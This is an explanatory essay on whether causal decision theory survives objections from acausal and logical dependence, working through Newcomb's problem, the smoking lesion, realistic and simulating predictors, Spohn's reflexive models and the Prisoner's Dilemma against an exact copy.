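# Can causal decision theory be defended against acausal and logical dependence?

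## What causal decision theory says and what is held against it

Causal decision theory (CDT) says that a rational agent chooses the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. CDT recommends taking both, since the choice cannot change what the box already contains. Its older rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), recommends the act that would be the best news. It therefore recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside.

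The two views agree about nearly every ordinary decision. They disagree when an act is evidence of a good or bad state of the world that it does not cause, and most objections to CDT rely on such cases. In these cases, a predictor has foreseen the act, or an exact copy of the agent is making the same choice elsewhere, or the distant past and the laws of nature entail what she will do. Critics claim that the outcome then depends on the act in a way that ought to matter to her, although the act does not cause it. This is called acausal dependence. Causal decision theorists reply that such dependence gives her no reason to act.

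### Expected utility and dominance

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 20 for someone who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. She should buy it at any price below $20.

The trouble starts when the probabilities vary with the act. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and who values the four possible outcomes like this:

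| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

She notices that the bottom row has higher utilities than the top row in both columns, and concludes that she should not study. Her reasoning resembles the sound principle that an agent should not choose a dominated act. But one act dominates another only if it does better in every state and the choice cannot affect which state obtains, and her choice can affect whether she passes. If she is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% confident without, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

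Dominance reasoning is therefore safe only when the states do not depend on the act. Requiring only that every combination of act and state be logically possible is too weak, because the student's table passes that test. Two stronger requirements are probabilistic independence, which holds when the act leaves the probability of each state unchanged, and causal independence, which holds when the act has no influence on the state. The student's table fails both, so nobody defends her reasoning. Requiring probabilistic independence leads to EDT, and requiring causal independence leads to CDT. According to the chapter, each camp accuses the other of a mistake like the student's.

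### The two rules

EDT scores an act A by the probability of each outcome O given that act:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × V(O), summed over the possible outcomes O.

Here V(O) is how much the agent values the outcome, and P(O | A) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(O and A) divided by P(A). A conditional probability measures evidence, whatever its source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on one toss raises the probability of heads on the next but does not influence it.

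David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), argued that cases like Newcomb's problem force causal distinctions into the theory of rational choice. His rule is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K), summed over the dependency hypotheses K.

A dependency hypothesis fully specifies how the things an agent cares about depend causally on her present acts. Exactly one is true, and she is usually unsure which. The student might consider three: that she would pass if and only if she studied, that she would pass either way, and that she would fail either way. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 fit the numbers above. Studying then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.7 × (−2) + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6, as before. The dominance argument no longer applies, because studying is the better act under the first hypothesis.

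A little algebra isolates the disagreement. The function V obeys a law that Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, sets out: the value of an act can be spread over any set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities, so long as each has its probability given the act. Spread over dependency hypotheses, EDT's score becomes

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(A and K).

The evidential rule differs from Lewis's only in using P(K | A) where he uses P(K). An evidential theorist treats the act under consideration as evidence about how the world is arranged, whereas a causal theorist holds her present opinion about that arrangement fixed across all the acts she compares. All the objections to CDT are in some way objections to holding that opinion fixed.

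### The smoking lesion

The standard case in favour of doing so comes from tobacco. In the 1950s it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than other people, and tobacco companies promoted the explanation that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. The explanation was false, but suppose that an agent believes it. She enjoys smoking a little and dreads cancer a great deal. She is certain that smoking does no harm, and she thinks that the probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains, because smoking is a sign of the gene. The values below are those of *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*:

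| | Cancer, whatever she does | No cancer, whatever she does |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | −9 | 1 |
| Abstains | −10 | 0 |

EDT gives smoking 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so she should abstain. For CDT, the two columns are the dependency hypotheses. If she thinks herself as likely to smoke as not, each column has probability 0.5, and smoking scores −4 and abstaining −5, so she should smoke. Other probabilities would change both scores but leave the gap at 1, since smoking dominates abstaining by 1 in each column. Abstaining would be evidence that she has better genes but wouldn't change them, so its only effect would be to deprive her of the pleasure of smoking.

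Robert Stalnaker had reached this conclusion in a letter of May 1972, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980), where he wrote that "only an ostrich" would count merely evidential relevance as a reason to act. In his more realistic version of the smoking case, the smoker thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a shared genetic cause explains the correlation. Stalnaker wanted a rule that would count only the causal part of such a mixed correlation, and CDT does so without any special provision for mixed cases.

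Statisticians call this structure confounding. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes it as a set of equations, one each for the lesion, smoking, cancer and utility, with the lesion as an input to both smoking and cancer. An EDT agent compares the average utility she expects among people who smoke with the average among people who do not. A CDT agent compares averages under an intervention. She replaces the equation for smoking with a fixed value and works out the consequences. The lesion's equation stays the same because smoking is not an input to it.

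Evidential theorists reply that if the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who feels the desire already has evidence that she has the gene, and acting on the desire gives her no more. Given the desire, cancer is as probable if she abstains as if she smokes, so EDT also recommends smoking. This is called the tickle defence because it assumes a noticeable inner "tickle". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics object that some agents do not know their own desires, and that others know them but not how they lead to a choice, so the choice itself can still be informative. The defence never applied to Stalnaker's smoker, who has no independent way to find out whether he has the disposition. Howard Sobel added that even where EDT recommends the right act, it does so for the wrong reason. That seems correct, because the tickle defence removes the correlation,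 and the objection was to what EDT recommends when the correlation remains.

### Counterfactuals, ordinary and backtracking

An earlier form of CDT makes no mention of dependency hypotheses. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, begin with the question that a person weighing a major decision asks about each act: what would happen if she performed it? An answer is a counterfactual, a statement of what would be the case if something were so. Their formula, which develops the one in Stalnaker's letter, is

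U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, O would result) × V(O), summed over the outcomes O.

The formula is causal only on one reading of "would". *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that someone obsessive about sleeping eight hours, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight, could naturally say "had I got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten". That is a backtracking counterfactual, which changes the past to fit a different present act. An ordinary counterfactual keeps the past as it was until about the time of the act, makes the smallest change that allows the act, and then lets events follow the usual laws. The smoker can truly say "if I abstained, I would turn out not to have the gene" only as a backtracking counterfactual, and using those would bring back the advice to abstain. Lewis said that only ordinary counterfactuals persuaded him.

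English speakers do not always observe the distinction. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that the distinction is a fact about the English conditional, but allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate the reading they need. The stipulation makes the theory definite, but it does not explain why a rational agent should base her decisions on conditionals of this sort and ignore the others.

Gallow states exact conditions under which the two causal formulas agree. Every available act must have a definite outcome that would result from it. Each outcome must settle everything the agent cares about and amount to a combination of an act with a state. A dependency hypothesis can then be a list of counterfactuals, one per act, stating the outcome each act would have. If a hypothesis K lists outcome O for act A, then A and K together guarantee O, so V(A and K) equals V(O). The probabilities of all the hypotheses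 that list O for A add up to the probability that O would result if A were done, so Lewis's sum equals Gibbard and Harper's.

The causal and counterfactual forms of causal decision theory can disagree when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose somebody charges $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false and have probability zero. Gibbard and Harper's formula therefore gives the bet the same score as declining it, even though the bet loses at least $99 either way. Lewis fixed this by letting the counterfactuals state chances. Each outcome would have a chance of one half, so the bet scores −99.5. Philosophers still dispute whether the theory is fundamentally about causes or counterfactuals, but the two forms give the same advice in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion.

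### Where acausal dependence comes from

The smoking lesion case involves the simplest kind of acausal dependence, a statistical correlation produced by a common cause. Once an agent learns enough about the cause, or about herself, her act may often give her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion.

Cases involving prediction are harder to explain away, because a predictor who studies an agent's reasoning can respond to all of her deliberation, including the part where she notices her own inclinations and tries to correct for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that attempts to reconcile EDT with CDT through self-knowledge may fail when the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does.

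When two processes share a computation, the link between them can be mathematical rather than statistical. If they compute the same function on the same input, they must return the same output, which is called logical dependence. *Causal decision theory*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of a language model playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a sibling instance. In this game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The entry objects that CDT would have the model ignore its belief that the sibling may reason as it does. This is slightly unfair, because a CDT agent does use her credence about what the other player will do, though she uses the same credence to evaluate both acts.

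Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from this kind of link. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a replacement for both older theories. Under FDT, an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output of that function would yield the best outcome. She therefore chooses as if she were fixing the output wherever the function is computed, whether in her own head, in a copy of her, or in a predictor's model of her.

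If determinism is true, the state of the world long before an agent's birth, together with the laws of nature, entails whatever she does, even if there is no predictor or copy of her. Had she acted otherwise, either that past or those laws would have had to be different. This usually doesn't matter in practice, because nothing she wants depends on the details of the remote past, but it does matter if someone offers her a bet on those details.

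### Three complaints

One objection to CDT is that its agents end up poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents achieve more utility than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT agents in the smoking lesion, and more than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. Evidential theorists had long made the same objection about Newcomb's problem. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that agents like him never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational and there was no million to be had by the time they chose. Who does better depends largely on the comparison. Among all the people who face the problem, those who take one box end up richer, but if two people have identically filled boxes, the one who takes both is always a thousand dollars ahead. Sjölander complains, with some justice, that writers in this field say one theory outperforms another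 without defining good performance. He measures performance by imagining a theory enforced on a whole population, which is also a substantive choice.

Another objection concerns the suppositions that CDT requires, and it would hold even if CDT never left agents worse off. To evaluate an act she will not perform, a CDT agent changes the act and holds fixed everything causally upstream of it. If an exact copy shares her computation, she must imagine one function returning two different outputs for the same input. If determinism holds, she must imagine a different act with the same past and the same laws. Neither situation is possible, and if K already includes the relevant past and laws, "A and K" is a contradiction with no obvious value. Defenders can reply that everyday counterfactuals also assume a small departure from the actual course of events, and nobody gives them up for that reason.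 This is a fair reply about the laws of nature, but less clearly so about mathematics, where no small departure is possible.

The remaining complaint is that CDT sometimes gives absurd advice. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy has a proposition P written on a slip of paper, and Suzie must choose between two bets on it. Bet 1 wins her $10 if P is true and loses her $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins her $1 if P is true and loses her $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is better whether or not P is true, so it dominates if her choice cannot causally affect P, and CDT recommends it. But the case links P to the causes of her choice, so that she is certain to lose if she takes Bet 1 and certain to win if she takes Bet 2. A causal theorist can still say that Suzie, having taken Bet 1, would have lost $10 on Bet 2. The theorist cannot so easily use Lewis's reply that the riches were reserved for the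 irrational, because Billy has not predicted anything or rewarded anyone in advance.

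## Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem that Nozick made famous. An agent may take an opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take it together with a visible $1,000 (two-boxing). A predictor examined her earlier, put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She knows all this, and that such predictions have usually been right.

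| | The million is in the box | The box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let R be the probability that the forecast is correct, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same whichever choice she makes. EDT uses probabilities conditional on the act:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

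One-boxing scores higher when 2R − 1 > 0.001, or R > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At R = 0.51, one-boxing scores 510,000 and two-boxing scores 491,000. At R = 0.9, the scores are 900,000 and 101,000.

For CDT, let p be her probability that the million is there, whichever act she is considering. Then

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both) = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

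Two-boxing wins by 1,000 whatever p and R may be, since it dominates one-boxing.

Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks Nozick was mistaken, and notes that philosophers often set the accuracy at a modest 90%. If Nozick was right, the intuition for one-boxing supports EDT less than it seems to, because EDT recommends taking one box at 60% accuracy as well as at 99%.

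### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Suppose that 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers face a predictor who is right nine times in ten about each group.

| | Find the million | Find the box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 90 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $0 each | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people, $1,001,000 each | 90 people, $1,000 each | $101,000 |

One-boxers ask why two-boxers are not rich if they are so rational. The question has some force because a two-boxer knows before she chooses that people who choose as she does usually leave with $1,000, and she has no reason to think herself an exception.

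Lewis replied that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. Gibbard and Harper had already argued similarly that if someone predicts irrational behaviour well and pays for it in advance, irrational people will do well. This explains how two-boxers could be rational and still end up poor, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts that two-boxing is rational. The predictor pays for the act it expects, whatever reasoning leads to it, and an evidential theorist will say that an agent who knows which act goes with the money should perform that act.

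A better version of the reply, which doesn't call anyone irrational, is that one-boxers and two-boxers faced different opportunities. Most one-boxers chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers chose between nothing and $1,000. Their winnings are therefore a poor measure of how well they chose, just as the wealth of two investors is a poor measure of their skill if one of them inherited a fortune. On this view, the fair comparison is within a column of the table, between people whose boxes were filled identically, and there two-boxers get $1,000 more.

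Evidential theorists answer that the agent does not know which column she is in. The people who share her evidence are spread over both columns, and sorting them by the contents of the box holds fixed something that EDT says she should not hold fixed. This is a fair answer, but the comparison by rows only restates EDT's formula as a count of people, and the comparison by columns does the same for the dominance argument, so neither adds much to the theory it supports.

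In *No Regrets* (2008), Frank Arntzenius tried to turn the challenge against EDT. Mary bets on a long series of baseball games in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A winning bet on the Yankees pays $1 and a losing one costs $2, while a winning bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a losing one costs $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If Mary follows EDT, she always bets on the Red Sox, because she prefers gaining $2 to gaining $1 when told she will win, and losing $1 to losing $2 when told she will lose. She averages 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.70 a game. Arntzenius's causal agent still treats the Yankees as favourites, because her bet has no influence on the game, so she bets on them and averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70.

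Arif Ahmed and Huw Price objected in 2012 that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong set of bets. Among the bets Mary is told she will win, those on the Red Sox earn more, and among the bets she is told she will lose, those on the Red Sox cost less. The evidential bettor ends up poorer because nine times in ten she is told that she will lose, compared with one time in ten for the causal bettor. So the evidential bettor can give the causal theorist's own excuse, that she had worse opportunities. The causal bettor's position is also odd, because if she is told that she will lose and expects to back the Yankees, she should conclude that the Red Sox will win, which is a reason to back them instead.

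In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Ian Wells endorsed the reply about opportunities and presented a new problem. He argued that in this problem followers of EDT predictably end up poorer than followers of CDT, although both have the same opportunities. Ahmed replied in 2020 that Wells's example does not have this feature. If Wells is right, evidential theorists can no longer use the challenge. Otherwise, it remains a dispute about which people to compare, and causal theorists have a principled reason to reject the comparison used against them.

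### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who decides, perhaps through education, which decision theory everyone follows. By this measure, the best theory is the one that makes average winnings highest. The measure does not sort people by what they chose or by what was in the box.

In his model, background traits such as age and education influence which theory a person follows, what she believes, what she does and what the predictor forecasts. The theory she follows can also influence the forecast directly, since it might show in her eye movements, body language or neural activity. Her act does not influence the forecast. If she takes both boxes, she receives the small sum x, plus the large sum z if the predictor did not expect her to take both.

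Making everyone follow CDT instead of EDT therefore has two effects. Each person gains x, because she now takes both boxes. She may also lose z, because the predictor may notice the difference. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. Then CDT does better on average when

Δ < x/z,

which is 0.001 for the usual sums. If Δ is 0.01, adopting CDT earns each person $1,000 and costs her $10,000 on average.

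The same ratio appears in EDT's condition for one-boxing, which is that the probability of a two-boxing forecast must be higher among two-boxers than among one-boxers by more than x/z. When the predictor is equally accurate about both groups, the difference is 2R − 1, which gives the threshold of 0.5005 for R. EDT's recommendation depends on the correlation between act and forecast, while Sjölander's measure depends on the effect of the theory on the forecast, and these can differ greatly. A predictor that relies only on age, sex and education might be right most of the time, but teaching people a different decision theory would not change its forecasts, so Δ would be zero and CDT would do better.

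The result assumes, among other things, that people's beliefs are correct in whatever respects their theory requires. It also assumes that any two theories that recommend the same act to everyone are equally likely to produce a forecast of two-boxing, so that no kind of two-boxer is harder to predict than another. The assumption about beliefs is more questionable than it looks. EDT followers rely on correlations in the original, mixed population, and when Δ is zero the policy itself destroys those correlations. An evidential theorist could fairly object that people who knew their theory had been imposed on them, and that the predictor had not taken this into account, would no longer treat their choice as evidence about the box, so EDT would recommend that they take both.

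His measure also includes the benefits of having followed a theory before the predictor made its forecast, which are distinct from the benefits of the choice in front of the boxes. A causal theorist can agree that those earlier benefits are real when Δ is large, because the theory influences the forecast in the ordinary causal way. She can also wish that someone had made her a one-boxer before the forecast. But his measure cannot be used to decide whether this gives her a reason to take one box later, because that is a question about the value of commitment.

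### A predictor that could exist

Neal blames fifty-seven years of disagreement on a failure to describe the problem in concrete terms, especially how the predictor works. He describes a predictor that needs only today's technology. It sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, how tall they are, or whether they have taken a philosophy course, and it knows how often people in each category take one box. He argues that groups of people differ in nearly all their habits, so it would be a coincidence if they all took one box equally often.

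Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% would take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% would. If the predictor forecast the majority choice in each category, it would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these two rates equal, it instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT and CDT begin to disagree.

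Collecting the data requires deceiving people, since they may not do with real money what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. The predictor has to tell a sample of people that it already has a certain accuracy, watch what they choose, and work out whether choices like theirs would allow that accuracy. If not, it starts again with a lower figure. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did something similar. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers earlier in the session, and 65% of them took one box. The program did not exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted roughly 70% of the people who took one box and roughly 70% of those who took both. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high, because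 they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

It is harder to ensure that the chooser still regards her own choice as evidence. Neal discusses a story, written by philosophers who favour one-boxing, in which a graduate student in philosophy takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The predictor had asked her only whether she was a philosophy student. She knew this and knew what philosophy students choose, so she could tell that the box was empty before deciding. Her choice gave her no further evidence about the box, so under EDT, too, she should have taken both boxes. Similarly, someone who knows the predictor's procedure and knows that she is in the larger category of the numerical example should give the million a probability of 0.139 whatever she does.

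A predictor of this kind therefore creates a real Newcomb problem only for people who don't know either their own category or how its members choose. Neal calculated what such people should believe when the overall accuracy is 0.7. If there are two equally large categories, and the chooser knows her own but has no idea how people in either behave, she should think the forecast 70% likely to be right about her. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, the figure is about 72% for someone in the larger and 63% for someone in the smaller. In his most lopsided example, a chooser thinks the forecast 76.9% likely to be right if she takes one box and only 28.7% likely to be right if she takes both. His definition of a Newcomb problem excludes this case because it requires the two figures to be nearly equal. Yet EDT would still recommend taking one box, because its recommendation depends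 only on whether the two probabilities add up to more than 100.1%. The theories can therefore conflict even in cases that his definition excludes.

Real choosers also know much about themselves that the predictor does not, including how their deliberation is going, and some will think their reasoning is too unusual for statistics to capture. Neal grants that only a trial could show whether the scheme would work. He needs only that people can easily imagine it, because they can then ask what they would do without having to imagine a being with mysterious powers.

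### From the lesion to the boxes

Neal thinks that one should take both boxes with such a predictor. He argues for this by slightly changing the smoking lesion problem, where nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. In the usual story, the lesion creates a desire to smoke. In his version, everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. Those who have it tend to reason causally, and so they smoke. The tickle defence doesn't help here, because the agent can't tell from her desires whether she has the lesion, and EDT seems to advise her to abstain.

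Ahmed regards such a lesion as absurd. He argues that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, which it could not do through their decision rule. Ellery Eells, another evidential theorist, objected that all rational people follow the same rule. Neal answers Ahmed by stipulating that everyone in the story knows the facts, and he replies to Eells that careful people have disagreed about decision rules for decades. He adds that EDT seems to imply that the agent should pay for a test that would show whether she has the lesion, and then smoke whatever the result. Paying for such a test would be strange, but EDT implies this only if paying is itself a sign that she does not have the lesion.

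His next case is an impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population. If most people in it would take one box, everyone's opaque box contains the million, and otherwise everyone's is empty. Suppose that the population is that of Toronto, and that the choosers know that either 80% or 20% of Torontonians take one box, but not which. A chooser who thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and regards herself as typical, should reason by Bayes' rule that if she takes one box, the probability of a one-boxing majority is

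(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore assigns one-boxing an expected value of 800,000 and two-boxing 201,000. But the one-boxers cannot ask the two-boxers why they are not rich, because either everybody in Toronto finds a million or nobody does, and in both cases every two-boxer goes home with $1,000 more than every one-boxer.

This example is effective, but it depends on looking at one city. If the predictor visits many cities, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%, then 80% of all one-boxers live in cities where the boxes are full, and only 20% of two-boxers do. The averages are again $800,000 and $201,000, and the old challenge returns. Neal accepts the parallel point about a similar case, and replies that nobody controls which group she belongs to, but evidential theorists never claimed otherwise. The impersonal version does show that the one-boxers' advantage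 comes entirely from differences between groups, and that one-boxing is a pure loss within each group.

When the predictor uses many categories, the chooser is in the same position but is uncertain about more things. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and the books they have read. Any of these differences might help explain both people's choices and the predictor's accuracy. He says that if the chooser knew exactly which causes linked her choice to the forecast, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the causes are, she should take both even without knowing them.

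Ahmed rejects this last step. He argues that her act is evidence about the box only before she learns the causes. She therefore faces two different problems and may rationally choose differently in them. He says that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT, and he is right that the argument would not persuade a consistent evidential theorist. It is a bigger problem for people who smoke in every version of the lesion story but take one box in Newcomb's problem, because they have to say which of these small changes makes the difference.

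FDT also has difficulty with this case. A predictor who consults statistics about height and birthplace does not compute the chooser's decision function, so FDT may have to recommend two-boxing, which would leave its followers as poor as CDT's. Neal considers whether an FDT agent could instead imagine her function producing different choices in everyone whose data the predictor used. He finds that extravagant, and it requires those people to have reasoned as she does, which nothing in the case guarantees.

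### Prediction by simulation

Many people find one-boxing most compelling when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal argues that a predictor could never be that accurate by using statistics about categories of people. Some people's choices will depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether a pencil breaks mid-calculation, and no data about other people would reveal that. He concludes that to be right 99.99% of the time, the predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts in detail, along with the room she is in. Nobody can do this now. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, though a good enough copy may be possible if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain.

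He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how a system works and not of what it is made of. A sufficiently detailed simulation would then be conscious, and would have the same thoughts as the person. Someone deliberating about the boxes could not tell which of the two she was. If she is the real person, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Two-boxing no longer dominates. If she thinks herself equally likely to be either, and wants the real person to have the money, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

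½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500.

So CDT recommends taking one box. Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson each suggested this in the mid-2000s, and the new paper works it out in detail.

The argument can survive a good deal of doubt about its assumptions. Let s be the chooser's probability that she is the simulation, and let c be the weight that she would then give to a dollar for the real person, where 1 means as much as a dollar of her own. One-boxing is better when

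s × c × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000.

If she cares fully about the real person, s need only exceed about 0.001. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that a simulation would be conscious, and in that case would think herself equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, then s is 0.005, which is enough. If s is 0.5, c need only exceed 0.001.

But some concern is necessary. A simulated chooser who cares only about herself gains nothing from either choice, so she should act as if she is real, and under CDT she should then take both boxes. Neal calls such indifference bizarre and perhaps incoherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so somebody who cared nothing for people very like herself would have no reason to care about her own future. This does not seem to follow, because the real chooser is not a later stage of the simulation. Both continue the life of the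 person whom the predictor examined, and one can care about one's own future without caring about a twin. Neal's own conditions for a Newcomb problem also require that participants not care what other participants receive, so he needs to exempt the simulation from that requirement.

Accurate prediction may also not require consciousness, since a predictor might work out the conclusion of someone's reasoning without reproducing the experience of reaching it. If the simulation has no experiences, the chooser knows that she is not the simulation, and Neal would treat the predictor like one who uses categories and take both boxes. He admits that nobody understands consciousness well enough to say whether a prediction could go beyond mere statistics without being detailed enough to be conscious. In such a case, CDT would recommend taking both boxes against a very accurate predictor, and the original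 objection to CDT would be as strong as ever. The simulation reply depends on a causal connection that is not explicit in the original problem, so it cannot defend CDT in cases without one.

Neal also considers a predictor who runs three imperfect simulations and follows the majority. If the real chooser and all the simulated ones can randomise, they do best to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, because a single two-boxer among the simulations does not change the forecast. The expected gain over certain one-boxing is eight cents. Sjölander had already shown that, in general, some randomising is best when a small increase in the probability of two-boxing raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by x/z times as much. The three-simulation case meets this condition. Neal takes even this small gain to refute the idea that real and simulated choosers are one person who must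 make a single choice.

### Spohn's causal case for one-boxing

Wolfgang Spohn, a causal decision theorist, argued for one-boxing in a way that doesn't require conscious simulations. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2011), he pointed out that an ordinary decision model represents what an agent's acts would cause but leaves out what causes the acts. But an agent can reflect that her acts are caused by her beliefs, desires and intentions, which Spohn calls her decision situation. A model that includes the decision situation is a reflexive decision model.

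In Newcomb's problem the predictor presumably succeeds by detecting something about the chooser's decision situation, so in the reflexive model that situation causes both the forecast and the act. An agent who asks which decision situation would be best may therefore count the forecast among its effects without departing from CDT. A situation that leads to one-boxing is worth R × 1,000,000, and one that leads to two-boxing is worth 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. These values are the same as EDT's, but the reasoning is causal, and it does not carry over to the smoking lesion. The lesion is a cause of the smoker's decision situation, not an effect, so Spohn's one-boxer can still smoke.

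The difficulty is that the predictor made its forecast before the agent began to deliberate, and she may never have heard of the problem until then. According to Neal, Spohn holds that her decision already existed in a latent form and that deliberation only reveals it. Neal objects that people can reconsider an opinion and come to a quite different one. Spohn's description is more plausible the better the predictor is, because a predictor could not be right nearly every time if people often surprised themselves. But revealing a state does not cause it. CDT tells an agent to consider what she can cause now, and by the time she faces the boxes, her earlier state of mind is in the past, as the forecast is. Spohn has to treat that earlier state as part of what the agent is choosing, which partly gives up the restriction that made the theory causal. His argument also depends on how the predictor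 works. If the predictor uses birthplace and height, the agent's decision situation has no effect on the forecast, and even the reflexive model tells her to take both boxes.

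## The Prisoner's Dilemma played against an exact copy

Much of the argument about Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. A Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies has no predictor, only a second agent who reasons just as the first one does. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, tells the story of Twinky and her clone, whom the police have arrested. Each must confess or stay silent, neither can influence the other, and neither cares what happens to the other. Twinky's prison sentence, in years, depends on both choices, and her clone's does in the same way:

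| | Her clone stays silent | Her clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 | 10 |
| Twinky confesses | 0 | 5 |

Confessing saves Twinky one year if her clone stays silent and five years if her clone confesses. Confessing therefore dominates silence, and CDT recommends it. If q is the probability that the clone confesses, Twinky expects to serve 5q years if she confesses and 1 + 9q if she stays silent, so confessing is better by 1 + 4q years for any q. Her clone reasons the same way, so both confess and serve five years each, when they could have served one year each by both staying silent.

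For EDT, let m be the probability that the two choices match, and suppose that it is the same whichever choice she makes. Then her expected sentences are

silence: m × 1 + (1 − m) × 10 = 10 − 9m

confession: m × 5 + (1 − m) × 0 = 5m

Silence gives the shorter expected sentence when 14m > 10, or when m is above about 0.714. At m = 0.9, she expects 1.9 years if she is silent and 4.5 if she confesses. With a perfect copy, the figures are 1 and 5.

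If Twinky were playing against a stranger whose choice was unconnected with hers, her choice would be no evidence about his, and she should confess under both EDT and CDT. Two rational strangers can end up worse off than two irrational ones, but few people take this familiar fact as a reason for one of them to stay silent. Twinky's case is unusual because she knows, while still deciding, that her clone will reach the same conclusion she does.

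### Lewis's argument that this is Newcomb's problem

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He changed the payoffs to make this easier to see. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other prisoner doesn't take her own thousand. Nothing a prisoner does now will affect whether she gets the million. Newcomb's problem is the same except that the million depends on a prediction of her choice.

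Lewis then removed that difference in stages. The choice must not be able to influence the prediction, but making the prediction in advance is only one way to ensure this. The million need only depend on some process whose result would justify a prediction, even if nobody makes one. A machine could run the process and pay out the money. The best process of this kind is simulation, in which someone makes a replica of the chooser, puts it in a replica of her situation and sees what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or a set of marks on paper. It could also be another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner.

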